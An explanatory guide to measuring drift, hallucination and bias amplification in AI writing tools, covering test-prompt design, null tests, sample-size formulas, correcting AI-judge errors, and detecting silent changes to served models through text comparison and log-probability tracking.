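# How to measure drift, hallucination and bias amplification in AI writing tools

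## What drift, hallucination and bias amplification mean in a writing tool

An AI writing tool is a product that uses a language model to draft, complete or edit text. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Email assistants, essay editors and general-purpose chatbots are examples of AI writing tools. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than a billion people use language models every week, most often for help with writing.

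Drift is a change over time in what a writing tool produces for the same inputs, beyond its ordinary variation between runs. Hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the relevant source does not support. Bias amplification occurs when the tool's output shows more of a measured bias than a stated reference, such as the text a user supplied. They need separate measurements because drift is judged against earlier output, hallucination against a source or the facts, and bias amplification against the level of bias in the reference.

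### The parts of a writing tool

A manager using a tool that drafts recommendation letters might type a few notes about a former employee and get a letter seconds later. To produce it, the product's software first places the notes beneath hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, that set the tone, length and format. In a step called retrieval, it may also search the company's files and add what it finds, such as old performance reviews. The software then sends all of this to an endpoint, the address through which a provider serves a model to customers' software. A router there picks a server, the server's chips run the model, and sampling settings control how the model's numbers become words. The interface displays the result, sometimes after a filter has screened it.

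A change in any of these parts can change the letter. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes into three layers. Changes in the model layer include new weights, which are the learned numbers inside a model, or the same weights at lower precision. The system layer includes hidden instructions, retrieval, filters and routing. In the surface layer, a chatbot and an endpoint behave differently under the same model name.

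A model can change while its name stays the same. Some names are aliases, which the provider points to the current version. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Other names include a date and refer to one fixed snapshot, which is safer but does not guarantee consistent behavior. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent identical prompts to a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, asking how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The overall pattern of nine measured effects had shifted (p = 0.005). The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, although that drop alone did not pass the stricter of two statistical tests.

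A writing tool's hidden instructions can affect its bias as much as the model does. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had one model write career plans for male and female students under two sets of instructions, with everything else fixed. They measured the agency gap, which is the difference between the men's and women's plans in the share of sentences that describe the person as active and achieving. Neutral instructions gave a gap of 0.019 in favour of men, small enough to be due to chance. Instructions that steered each sex toward stereotyped careers gave a gap of 0.343, almost entirely because the plans for women became less active. The second set was deliberately biased, so the experiment shows how much instructions can change a model's output, not how biased ordinary products are.

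Ordinary instructions have side effects too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction the company added to its coding product in April 2026, which capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release. In the preceding weeks, the company had also lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's pause. None of this affected the endpoint, so a customer who tested only the endpoint would have found nothing wrong. This is a good reason to test the finished product as well.

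Server faults can also change a tool's output. In August 2025 a faulty configuration put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. In its worst hour, a separate routing error sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong group of servers.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the text is finished.

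Temperature, written T, sets how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a letter so far consists of the words "Anna is", and only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

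| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| kind | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| bold | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, so "reliable" has a log probability of about −0.41.

The model computes the scores for the next word from the text so far, so each word affects everything after it. Two drafts from the same notes will therefore usually differ even if nobody has changed anything, and some of this run-to-run noise remains at a temperature of zero. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. For example, Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models in Facchini's study, does not let them set it.

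### One letter, three comparisons

Suppose the manager's notes read: "Anna Novak, analyst, four years on my team. Led the move to the new billing system, finished two weeks early. Trained two new hires." In January the tool drafts this:

> Anna led our move to a new billing system and finished it two weeks early. She also trained two new hires.

In May the same notes produce this:

> Anna was a warm and supportive presence during our move to a new billing system, which finished two weeks early. She also trained two new hires and won our Employee of the Year award.

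The difference between the January and May letters may be drift, or it may be random variation between drafts. Only repeated drafts from both dates can separate the two. The notes also have to stay the same, because drift here means a change in the tool. Statisticians have long used the word for a change in the incoming data, as when a bank leaves its credit model alone but the predictions get worse because the people applying for loans have changed. If managers began to write shorter notes in May, the letters would change even if the tool had not. Running the January notes again rules out that explanation.

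Drift can be harmless or even an improvement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the term "behavioral drift" only for unintended changes that can break what an application expects, but a tester has to find a change before judging it. Facchini separates version drift, where the provider changes how it serves a model, from product drift, where the same name comes to refer to a different model. The two can look the same from outside, and Facchini could not tell which one caused the shift in GPT-4.1.

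The award is a hallucination because nothing in the notes supports it. A reader needs only the May letter and the notes to check this. Anna may have won the award, but the tool still made up the claim, and a manager who signs the letter vouches for it.

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer contradicts the passage but is true of the real world. The paper proposes fixing the reference in advance, along with a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. For the letter tool, the reference might be the notes plus any performance reviews that retrieval added,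 with the notes taking precedence where they conflict. Researchers still disagree about whether an unsupported statement counts as a hallucination when nobody has shown it to be false.

For an editing tool, the user's own draft is the natural reference. Abdulhai and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correct only the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars. The model reversed the student's claim that the perks did not outweigh the cons, writing instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

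Anna's letter may also be a case of bias amplification. The notes record that Anna led the project, but the May letter describes her only as a supportive presence. If the same notes about an Adam Novak still produce "Adam led our move to a new billing system", and the contrast holds up over many drafts and many pairs of names, then the tool has added the difference, because the notes describe both people the same way.

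*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English learners, expresses amplification as the disparity between groups in a model's output minus the disparity in its training data. The same subtraction works with the manager's notes in place of the training data. If the letters have an agency gap of 0.10 and the notes have none, the tool has added 0.10. If the notes already had a gap of 0.08, it has added 0.02.

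Letters that people write unaided also carry gender cues, so zero bias is not a safe default for the reference. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), classifiers predicted applicants' gender from real letters with up to 68% accuracy, even after the researchers had anonymized the letters and removed gendered wording. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models typically exaggerate bias relative to both their training data and the people who produced it. A particular tool could exaggerate bias relative to only one of these, so a report of amplification means little unless the tester names the reference.

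*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) made a comparison like the one between Anna and Adam. It swapped the names and genders in biographies, then had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write reference letters from them. Both models wrote a larger share of active, achieving sentences about men. In one pair of letters based on the same career, ChatGPT described the woman as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry". The same design can be used to test a current tool, but the numbers do not carry over because those models are long out of date.

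Wan and colleagues also looked separately at the sentences that the biography did not support. In ChatGPT's letters about women, these invented sentences were less active in tone than the letters as a whole. They call this hallucination bias, and an update could introduce it. Suppose 4% of a tool's letters contain an invented claim, whether they are about women or men, and an update raises the rate to 10% for women only. If a fifth of a company's letters are about women, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 5.2%. Someone tracking that rate over a few hundred letters could easily mistake the rise for noise, and an audit of tone alone would miss it. To find it, a tester has to check claims in letters about both groups, before and after the update.

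### Three levels of access

How much a tester can measure depends on what the provider exposes. Every writing tool at least returns text, which is enough to check claims against notes, rerun old inputs and run a matched-input audit. This audit feeds the tool inputs that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. Nearly all the bias research that Marin-Llobet and colleagues review also came from outsiders without access to model internals, training data or deployment settings.

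Detecting a small change from text takes many drafts, because each draft shows only which token the model chose, not how likely it was. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "reliable" after "Anna is" from 0.67 to 0.60. A tester would need roughly 750 drafts from each version to detect the change by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change).

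Some endpoints return log probabilities along with the text, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a single request gives a token's probability directly, with some noise. In tests on small open models, Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to detect changes as small as one additional training step. The method does not show what changed or whether the letters got better or worse. It is also often unavailable, because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities on request.

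An organization has full access when it holds the model's weights and runs the model on its own machines. The organization then decides when the model changes and can keep the old version for comparison, although its staff can still alter the instructions or the retrieval. It can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token, and build an internal probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to detect a property such as likely falsehood.

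Open weights do not give this control when another company serves them. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes on commercial endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. The host may also run the weights at lower numerical precision, which can alter the output. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but that Groq, which serves the same model, does not.

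## Designing the comparison: prompts, repeated runs and scoring

Testing a writing tool means comparing sets of its output, such as letters from January and May, or letters about women and men. In each case, the tester generally collects realistic inputs, runs each one several times under recorded settings, and scores the results without knowing which version produced them. The tester also needs to know how much the scores differ when nothing has changed.

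### Choosing the test prompts

A test prompt is an input that a tester writes or samples to measure a tool's behavior. For the letter tool, it is a manager's notes plus any files that retrieval would add. The tool's logs are the best source of prompts, because invented notes are likely to be neater and more complete than the ones managers type. OpenAI similarly advises customers replacing a retiring model to run representative requests on both models before switching.

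A simple random sample reflects typical use but can miss rare cases. If 2% of letters concern people who left after a dispute, 200 random prompts will include about four such cases. A tester who cares about those cases can draw 50 separately, then weight them back to 2% when reporting an overall rate. Real notes also contain personal details, and any replacement names must stay the same in every run because a name can change the letter.

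The tester needs two sets of prompts, one frozen and one fresh. The frozen set stays the same, word for word, so a difference between dates cannot come from the inputs. But it goes out of date as managers find new uses for the tool, and developers who keep seeing the results may tune the tool to those prompts. Each round therefore also needs a fresh set from recent use, which the tester runs on both the old and new versions of the tool if the old one is still available. If the new version does worse than the old one on the fresh set but not on the frozen set, the frozen set no longer represents what the tool is used for.

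### Recording the settings and repeating the runs

For every run, the tester should save the full output, the date and time, the model's name, the company serving it, the hidden instructions, the retrieved files, the temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed. The date matters because the model behind an alias can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the company pointed its alias "chat-latest" at a newer model and said it would keep updating the alias. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends using fixed versions for consistent output and regularly testing the customer's own application.

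Testers should also record refusals and failed requests as separate outcomes. If an update makes the tool refuse one in ten sets of notes, a tester who discards refusals will miss that change. A tester who counts each refusal as a letter with no false claims will make the new version look more accurate than it is.

The test should use the same temperature as the product. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the tester wants to study the lower temperature itself. Suppose a model writes that Anna "led" a project 55% of the time and "supported" it 45% of the time. At temperature zero it would, in principle, always write "led". An update that cut the 55% to 51% would then be invisible, while one that cut it to 49% would look like a complete reversal.

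Run-to-run noise persists even at a temperature of zero. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured this noise in gpt-4o-mini, run through OpenAI's endpoint, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model run on a local machine. The prompts fell into five categories, from loose requests for advice to tasks with strict rules, and Nicholson ran each one 20 or 30 times per condition. The prompt stayed identical in one condition, changed slightly in wording in another, and included the model's previous answer in a third.

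Nicholson divided the number of distinct outputs by the total number of runs. A second measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of words two outputs share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Condition | gpt-4o-mini: distinct outputs | gpt-4o-mini: word overlap | Llama: distinct outputs | Llama: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
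| Temperature 0, reworded prompt | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Temperature 0.7, same prompt | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 0.7, reworded prompt | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A share of 0.24 means about seven different texts in 30 runs. A perfectly repeatable model would still score 0.03 to 0.05, because identical runs produce one text. Reusing the previous answer made little difference to the share of distinct texts at a temperature of zero (0.20 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.10 for Llama). Rewording the prompt more than doubled the share for both models, which is a good reason to keep the wording of prompts fixed.

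The gap between the two models is harder to interpret. Llama ran alone on one chip with fixed random seeds, whereas gpt-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers under settings Nicholson could not see, so the gap could come from the models or from how they were served. It is also unclear exactly which models Nicholson tested. The paper calls the OpenAI version gpt-4o-mini-20250501, but OpenAI's list of retiring models gives a version dated July 18, 2024. The paper also describes the Llama model in one place as Llama 3, released in May 2025.

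Word overlap can mislead in both directions, as Nicholson acknowledges, because a harmless paraphrase lowers it and a serious change may barely affect it. "Anna led our move to a new billing system" and "Anna supported our move to a new billing system" have an overlap of 0.8, far above the average for two ordinary runs at a temperature of 0.7. Overlap is useful for describing run-to-run noise, but the tester has to score the property that matters, such as whether the letter credits Anna with leading the move.

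### The null test and the known change

A null test compares two samples from the same model version. The tester runs every prompt twice on the January version, labels one set A and the other B, and analyzes them as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. If such gaps are often 3 percentage points, a 2-point gap between January and May is weak evidence of drift.

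The null test also checks the statistics. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran null tests on 40 model configurations. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of them, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it had excluded zero in ten, the intervals would have been too narrow. This often happens when related answers are treated as independent.

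Two samples taken on the same afternoon reflect only the noise from that afternoon. In Kaplan's experiments, scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A tester who relies on a commercial endpoint should spread the null runs over several days and alternate requests between the old and new versions when both are available.

A procedure that never raises a false alarm might also miss real changes. To check for this, the tester makes a deliberate change of known size. For example, the tester could take 1,000 claims that people have verified, replace 20 with invented awards or job titles, and see whether the measured rate of false claims rises by about 2 percentage points. This tests only the scoring. To test the whole procedure, the tester could instruct the tool to invent an award in a random 5% of letters. Repeating either test with progressively smaller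 changes shows when the procedure starts to miss them. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, so the procedure may catch natural errors less often than these tests suggest.

When a comparison finds no difference, the tester should report how large a change it could have missed. Suppose the rate of false claims in May is 0.3 percentage points higher than in January, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.5. The data are good evidence against a rise of 2 points, but a rise of 1 point is still quite possible.

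### How many prompts and claims to use

Some notes are harder than others. Sparse notes leave more room for invention than detailed ones, whichever version writes the letter. Giving both versions the same notes and subtracting their scores prompt by prompt removes much of this variation. Miller gives the variance of the paired difference as:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their mean scores, which halves the number of prompts needed. Paired scores also give the flip rate, the share of prompts whose scored outcome differs between the versions.

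Repeated runs reduce the remaining noise, but only up to a point. Miller's formula for the number of prompts n is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

The first two numbers set the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real change. The smallest change worth detecting is δ, ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the versions, σ² is each version's run-to-run variance, and K is the number of runs per prompt.

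Suppose the chance that a letter calls the employee a leader is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the notes, and these chances have a correlation of 0.5 between the versions. Running 200 prompts once per version can then detect a change as small as 12.8 percentage points. Five runs of each prompt lower this to 7.7 points and ten runs to 6.8, but no number of runs can lower it below 5.7, because the 200 prompts are only a sample. Running 2,000 different prompts once costs the same as running 200 prompts ten times, and can detect a change as small as 4 points. When real notes are plentiful, money is therefore better spent on new prompts than on many repeats, but a few repeats are still worthwhile because the null test depends on them.

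For rates of false claims, testers often start with the formula for two separate samples. Suppose the January version gets 4% of its claims wrong and the tester wants to detect a rise to 6%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The tester needs about 1,860 independent claims from each version, or about 6,740 to detect a rise to only 5%. Pairing the letters by their notes can reduce these numbers, but the tester needs a pilot study to learn by how much. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes the two-sample calculation and can correct for making many comparisons.

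The word "independent" matters here, because claims from the same letter tend to be right or wrong together. If retrieval brings up another employee's performance review, one letter may contain half a dozen errors. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, where m is the number of claims per document and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same document:

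Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten claims per letter and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the tester needs about 3,530 claims, from roughly 350 letters per version. With a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 6,900 claims. Even a weak correlation therefore means checking many more claims when documents are long, and adding letters helps more than checking more claims in each one.

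Paraphrases of one question are not independent of each other, and neither are repeated runs of one set of notes. Kaplan used six wordings of each of 30 questions, which gave 180 prompts, but treated the 30 questions as the independent units. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so they carried only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions.

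One way to get reliable confidence intervals is to resample whole sets of notes, keeping each set together with all its paraphrases, runs and claims from both versions. The tester draws sets at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then calculates the difference between the versions. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

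### Scoring blind and checking the AI judge

Whoever scores the letters, whether a person or an AI judge (a language model used to score another model's output), should not know which version wrote them. The tester removes dates and version labels, gives each letter a random number and shuffles the two sets together. A scorer may still recognize a version by its style, but this blinding removes the labels that could lead the scorer to expect improvement.

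An AI judge can check thousands of claims, but it makes mistakes. To measure them, people label a sample of the same claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. When the task is to find false claims, the judge's sensitivity is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims it leaves alone.

The share of claims that the judge flags mixes correct detections with false alarms:

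flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, rearrange this into a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20% of claims. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.80, or 18.75%.

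That figure is less precise than it looks, because the judge's error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the judge scored 2,000 independent claims, and people had labeled 100 false and 100 sound ones to measure its errors, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 23%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Having the judge score more claims would barely narrow the interval, so any further money would be better spent on human labels, mainly for sound claims.

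The judge's errors are especially damaging when false claims are rare. With the same judge, true rates of 4% and 6% would appear as flagged rates of 8.2% and 9.8%. At the 4% rate, more than half the flags would be false alarms. The 2-point rise would also shrink to 1.6 points, and the flagged rates would vary more from sample to sample. Detecting the rise would therefore take about 5,000 independent claims per version rather than 1,860, even if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly.

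Measuring the judge's sensitivity is also slow at these rates, because a random sample of 500 claims contains only about 20 false ones. If the judge catches 17 of the 20, its sensitivity could plausibly be from 0.64 to 0.95. People can label extra claims that the judge has flagged, but the analysis then has to account for the uneven sampling.

Researchers disagree about whether a tester can reuse the judge's error rates for a new version. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of true and false claims changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a claim is true. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that condition fails. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points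 behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

An update to a writing tool could cause the same trouble by making unsupported claims more fluent or supported ones more unusual. Suppose that 4% of claims are false both before and after an update, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 on the new version's prose. A tester who corrects the new results using the judge's old error rates will report a rise from 4% to 6.4%. Because a small drop in specificity can look like a change in the tool, each version needs its own human-labeled sample.

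With separate samples, Fiedler generally favors another correction, called PPI++. It starts with the error rate people found in their sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the share of all claims the judge flagged and the share it flagged in that sample. The less the judge agrees with people, the smaller the adjustment. In the biology example, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. A judge that poor warrants a weaker conclusion or more human scoring.

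### A judge that gave opposite results a month apart

An AI judge can also change between two measurements. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports an apparently dramatic case. In the experiment, a program chose among 11 instructions for a model, such as "Solve step by step". GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the program gave more weight to instructions whose answers won. Liu then measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another, on a scale where zero means no carry-over and anything above 0.5 is substantial.

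In May 2026 the average over eight repetitions was 1.176. In June Liu ran the same experiment with the same dated model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got exactly zero all eight times. Liu concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation. The difference is too large to be chance (p < 0.0001), but ruling out chance does not show that an update, rather than something else, caused it.

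OpenAI's stated policy is some evidence against an update. According to its documentation page *chatgpt 4o latest*, dated versions exist so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". The company did not announce this version's retirement until October 14, 2026, so the June result was not part of a planned shutdown. This evidence is weak, though, because Facchini found a shift in a dated version of GPT-4.1.

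Liu's own later results are a more serious problem for the theory. The May and June runs both went through api2d, a company that resells access to models. On June 27 Liu reran the experiment under the same model name through a different reseller, DMXAPI, and the effect came back, with an average of 1.254 over five repetitions. If OpenAI had changed the model, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks, or the change would have had to reach only one reseller's customers. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a replication on the official endpoint, but the paper's list of limitations says that nobody attempted such a replication.

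The eight results of exactly zero are also suspicious. The program chose its instructions at random, and in Liu's calibration runs even a judge that picked winners at random produced uneven weights. Exact zeros would be expected if the weights never moved, perhaps because requests failed or the software could not read the replies. Liu also discards another set of GPT-4o results in the paper as a "data artifact" because its values were zero. Exact zeros appeared in 83% of the runs with one Qwen model and 97% of those in which DeepSeek judged its own answers, so the fault may lie in the test software.

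The first reseller may instead have served a different model in June. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, using test questions whose answers help to identify a model, and 11 failed. A model's name on a reseller's endpoint is therefore weak evidence of which model is answering. The researchers masked the resellers' names, so we can't tell from the audit whether api2d was one of them.

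A failed request, a software fault or a substitution by the reseller would explain the evidence at least as well as a silent update by OpenAI, and the effect's return on June 27 makes these explanations more likely. The raw replies from June could partly settle the question by showing whether GPT-4o returned usable verdicts. Sending the same comparisons to OpenAI's own endpoint on the same day would have helped test whether the reseller was responsible.

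In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a judge as they happen. The tester keeps a fixed set of texts with human scores, called anchors, and has the current judge score them again at regular intervals. The texts never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge, not the product under test. When Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

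Each time a tester repeats an ordinary significance test, there is also another chance of a false alarm. In Li's runs where nothing had changed, repeating a 5% test after every new score raised a false alarm 75% of the time. Li instead uses a running tally of evidence that keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a set limit, however often the tester checks. A tester who makes only a few comparisons can set their dates in advance and correct for the number of comparisons.

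## Testing whether the served model has changed

The simplest question about drift is whether an endpoint still produces the same distribution of text, meaning the set of possible outputs for a prompt and the probability of each. Testing this doesn't require anyone to score the letters, so a tester can repeat the test daily or even hourly.

Providers' own labels are a poor substitute for such a test. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied gives outsiders a way to confirm that an endpoint serves the model described in its safety evaluations. OpenAI's older interface attaches a code called a system fingerprint to each response, to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model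 names. The steadiest dated version returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. Many of these configurations may write identical text, so a new code is not evidence that the text has changed. OpenAI now lists the fingerprint field as deprecated.

### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test. The tester collects outputs from a reference and from the endpoint, measures the distance between the two sets, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or, to test for drift, the same endpoint at an earlier date.

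Their distance is a version of a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. For each pair of texts written from the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance is then:

distance = average matches within January + average matches within May − 2 × average matches between January and May

Suppose two January drafts begin "Anna led our move", two May drafts begin "Anna supported our move", and each word is one token. Drafts from the same month match in all four positions, while drafts from different months match in three. The distance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. If the drafts from both months came from the same distribution, the distance would average zero over many samples.

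A permutation test shows whether the distance could be noise. For each set of notes, the tester pools the drafts from both months, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. The tester repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repeats that give a distance at least as large as the original distance.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, using ten completions of 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts. The changes included lower numerical precision and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a change about three times in four. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. In a separate experiment using passages from Wikipedia as prompts, it detected extra training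 on computer code more than half the time, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of an update.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its text differed from the output of Meta's published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. They flagged eleven, including all four run by Perplexity. The text from one of these was about as far from the output of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was. No audit cost more than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

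### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities carry more information than sampled text, but they vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch affects the arithmetic. Checking for exact equality would therefore raise constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues average out the noise with this procedure:

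1. Send a short, fixed prompt, such as the letter "x", and request one token of output with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request, for example ten times on each date.
3. Average each token's log probability on each date. If a response omits a token that appears in others, use the lowest value in that response, because the missing value can't be higher.
4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then take the mean of these differences over all the tokens.
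5. Shuffle the responses between the dates and recalculate to get a p-value, as in the test on text.

With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as token i's averages on the two dates, the fourth step is:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Take the prompt "Anna is" and the three possible next tokens from the first section. Suppose that an update lowers the probability of "reliable" from about 0.67 to 0.60, and that the tester makes four requests on each date:

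| Token | January readings | January average | May readings | May average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | −0.40, −0.42, −0.41, −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.51, −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.10 |
| kind | −1.42, −1.39, −1.41, −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.24, −1.25, −1.22, −1.25 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| bold | −2.43, −2.39, −2.41, −2.41 | −2.41 | −2.21, −2.23, −2.20, −2.20 | −2.21 | 0.20 |

The statistic is (0.10 + 0.17 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.157. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the January and May labels swapped give a value that large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. Eight requests are enough here, rather than the roughly 750 drafts per version needed with text alone, because the noise is much smaller than the change.

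To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it a little further, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied it to five open models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and tested three methods on the resulting 290 variants. Two of the methods were model equality testing and a comparison of accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The detection score in the table is the chance that a comparison involving a real change gets a higher test statistic than one involving no change, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

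| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. The costs are for one new response per prompt each hour, at GPT-4.1 prices. A complete test uses 20 responses per prompt, so collecting all of them again every hour would cost about 20 times as much. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, an inexpensive form of training that changes a model much less than ordinary training does.

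The researchers also sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint, so there were probably about 35 separate events.

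The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed any of them. The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier detections. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but comparing neighboring days can miss gradual drift, which a tester can catch by also comparing each day with a fixed baseline.

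Providers can also make such monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which raises the cost of a monitoring method that needs only one token. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so outside testers should check the terms first.

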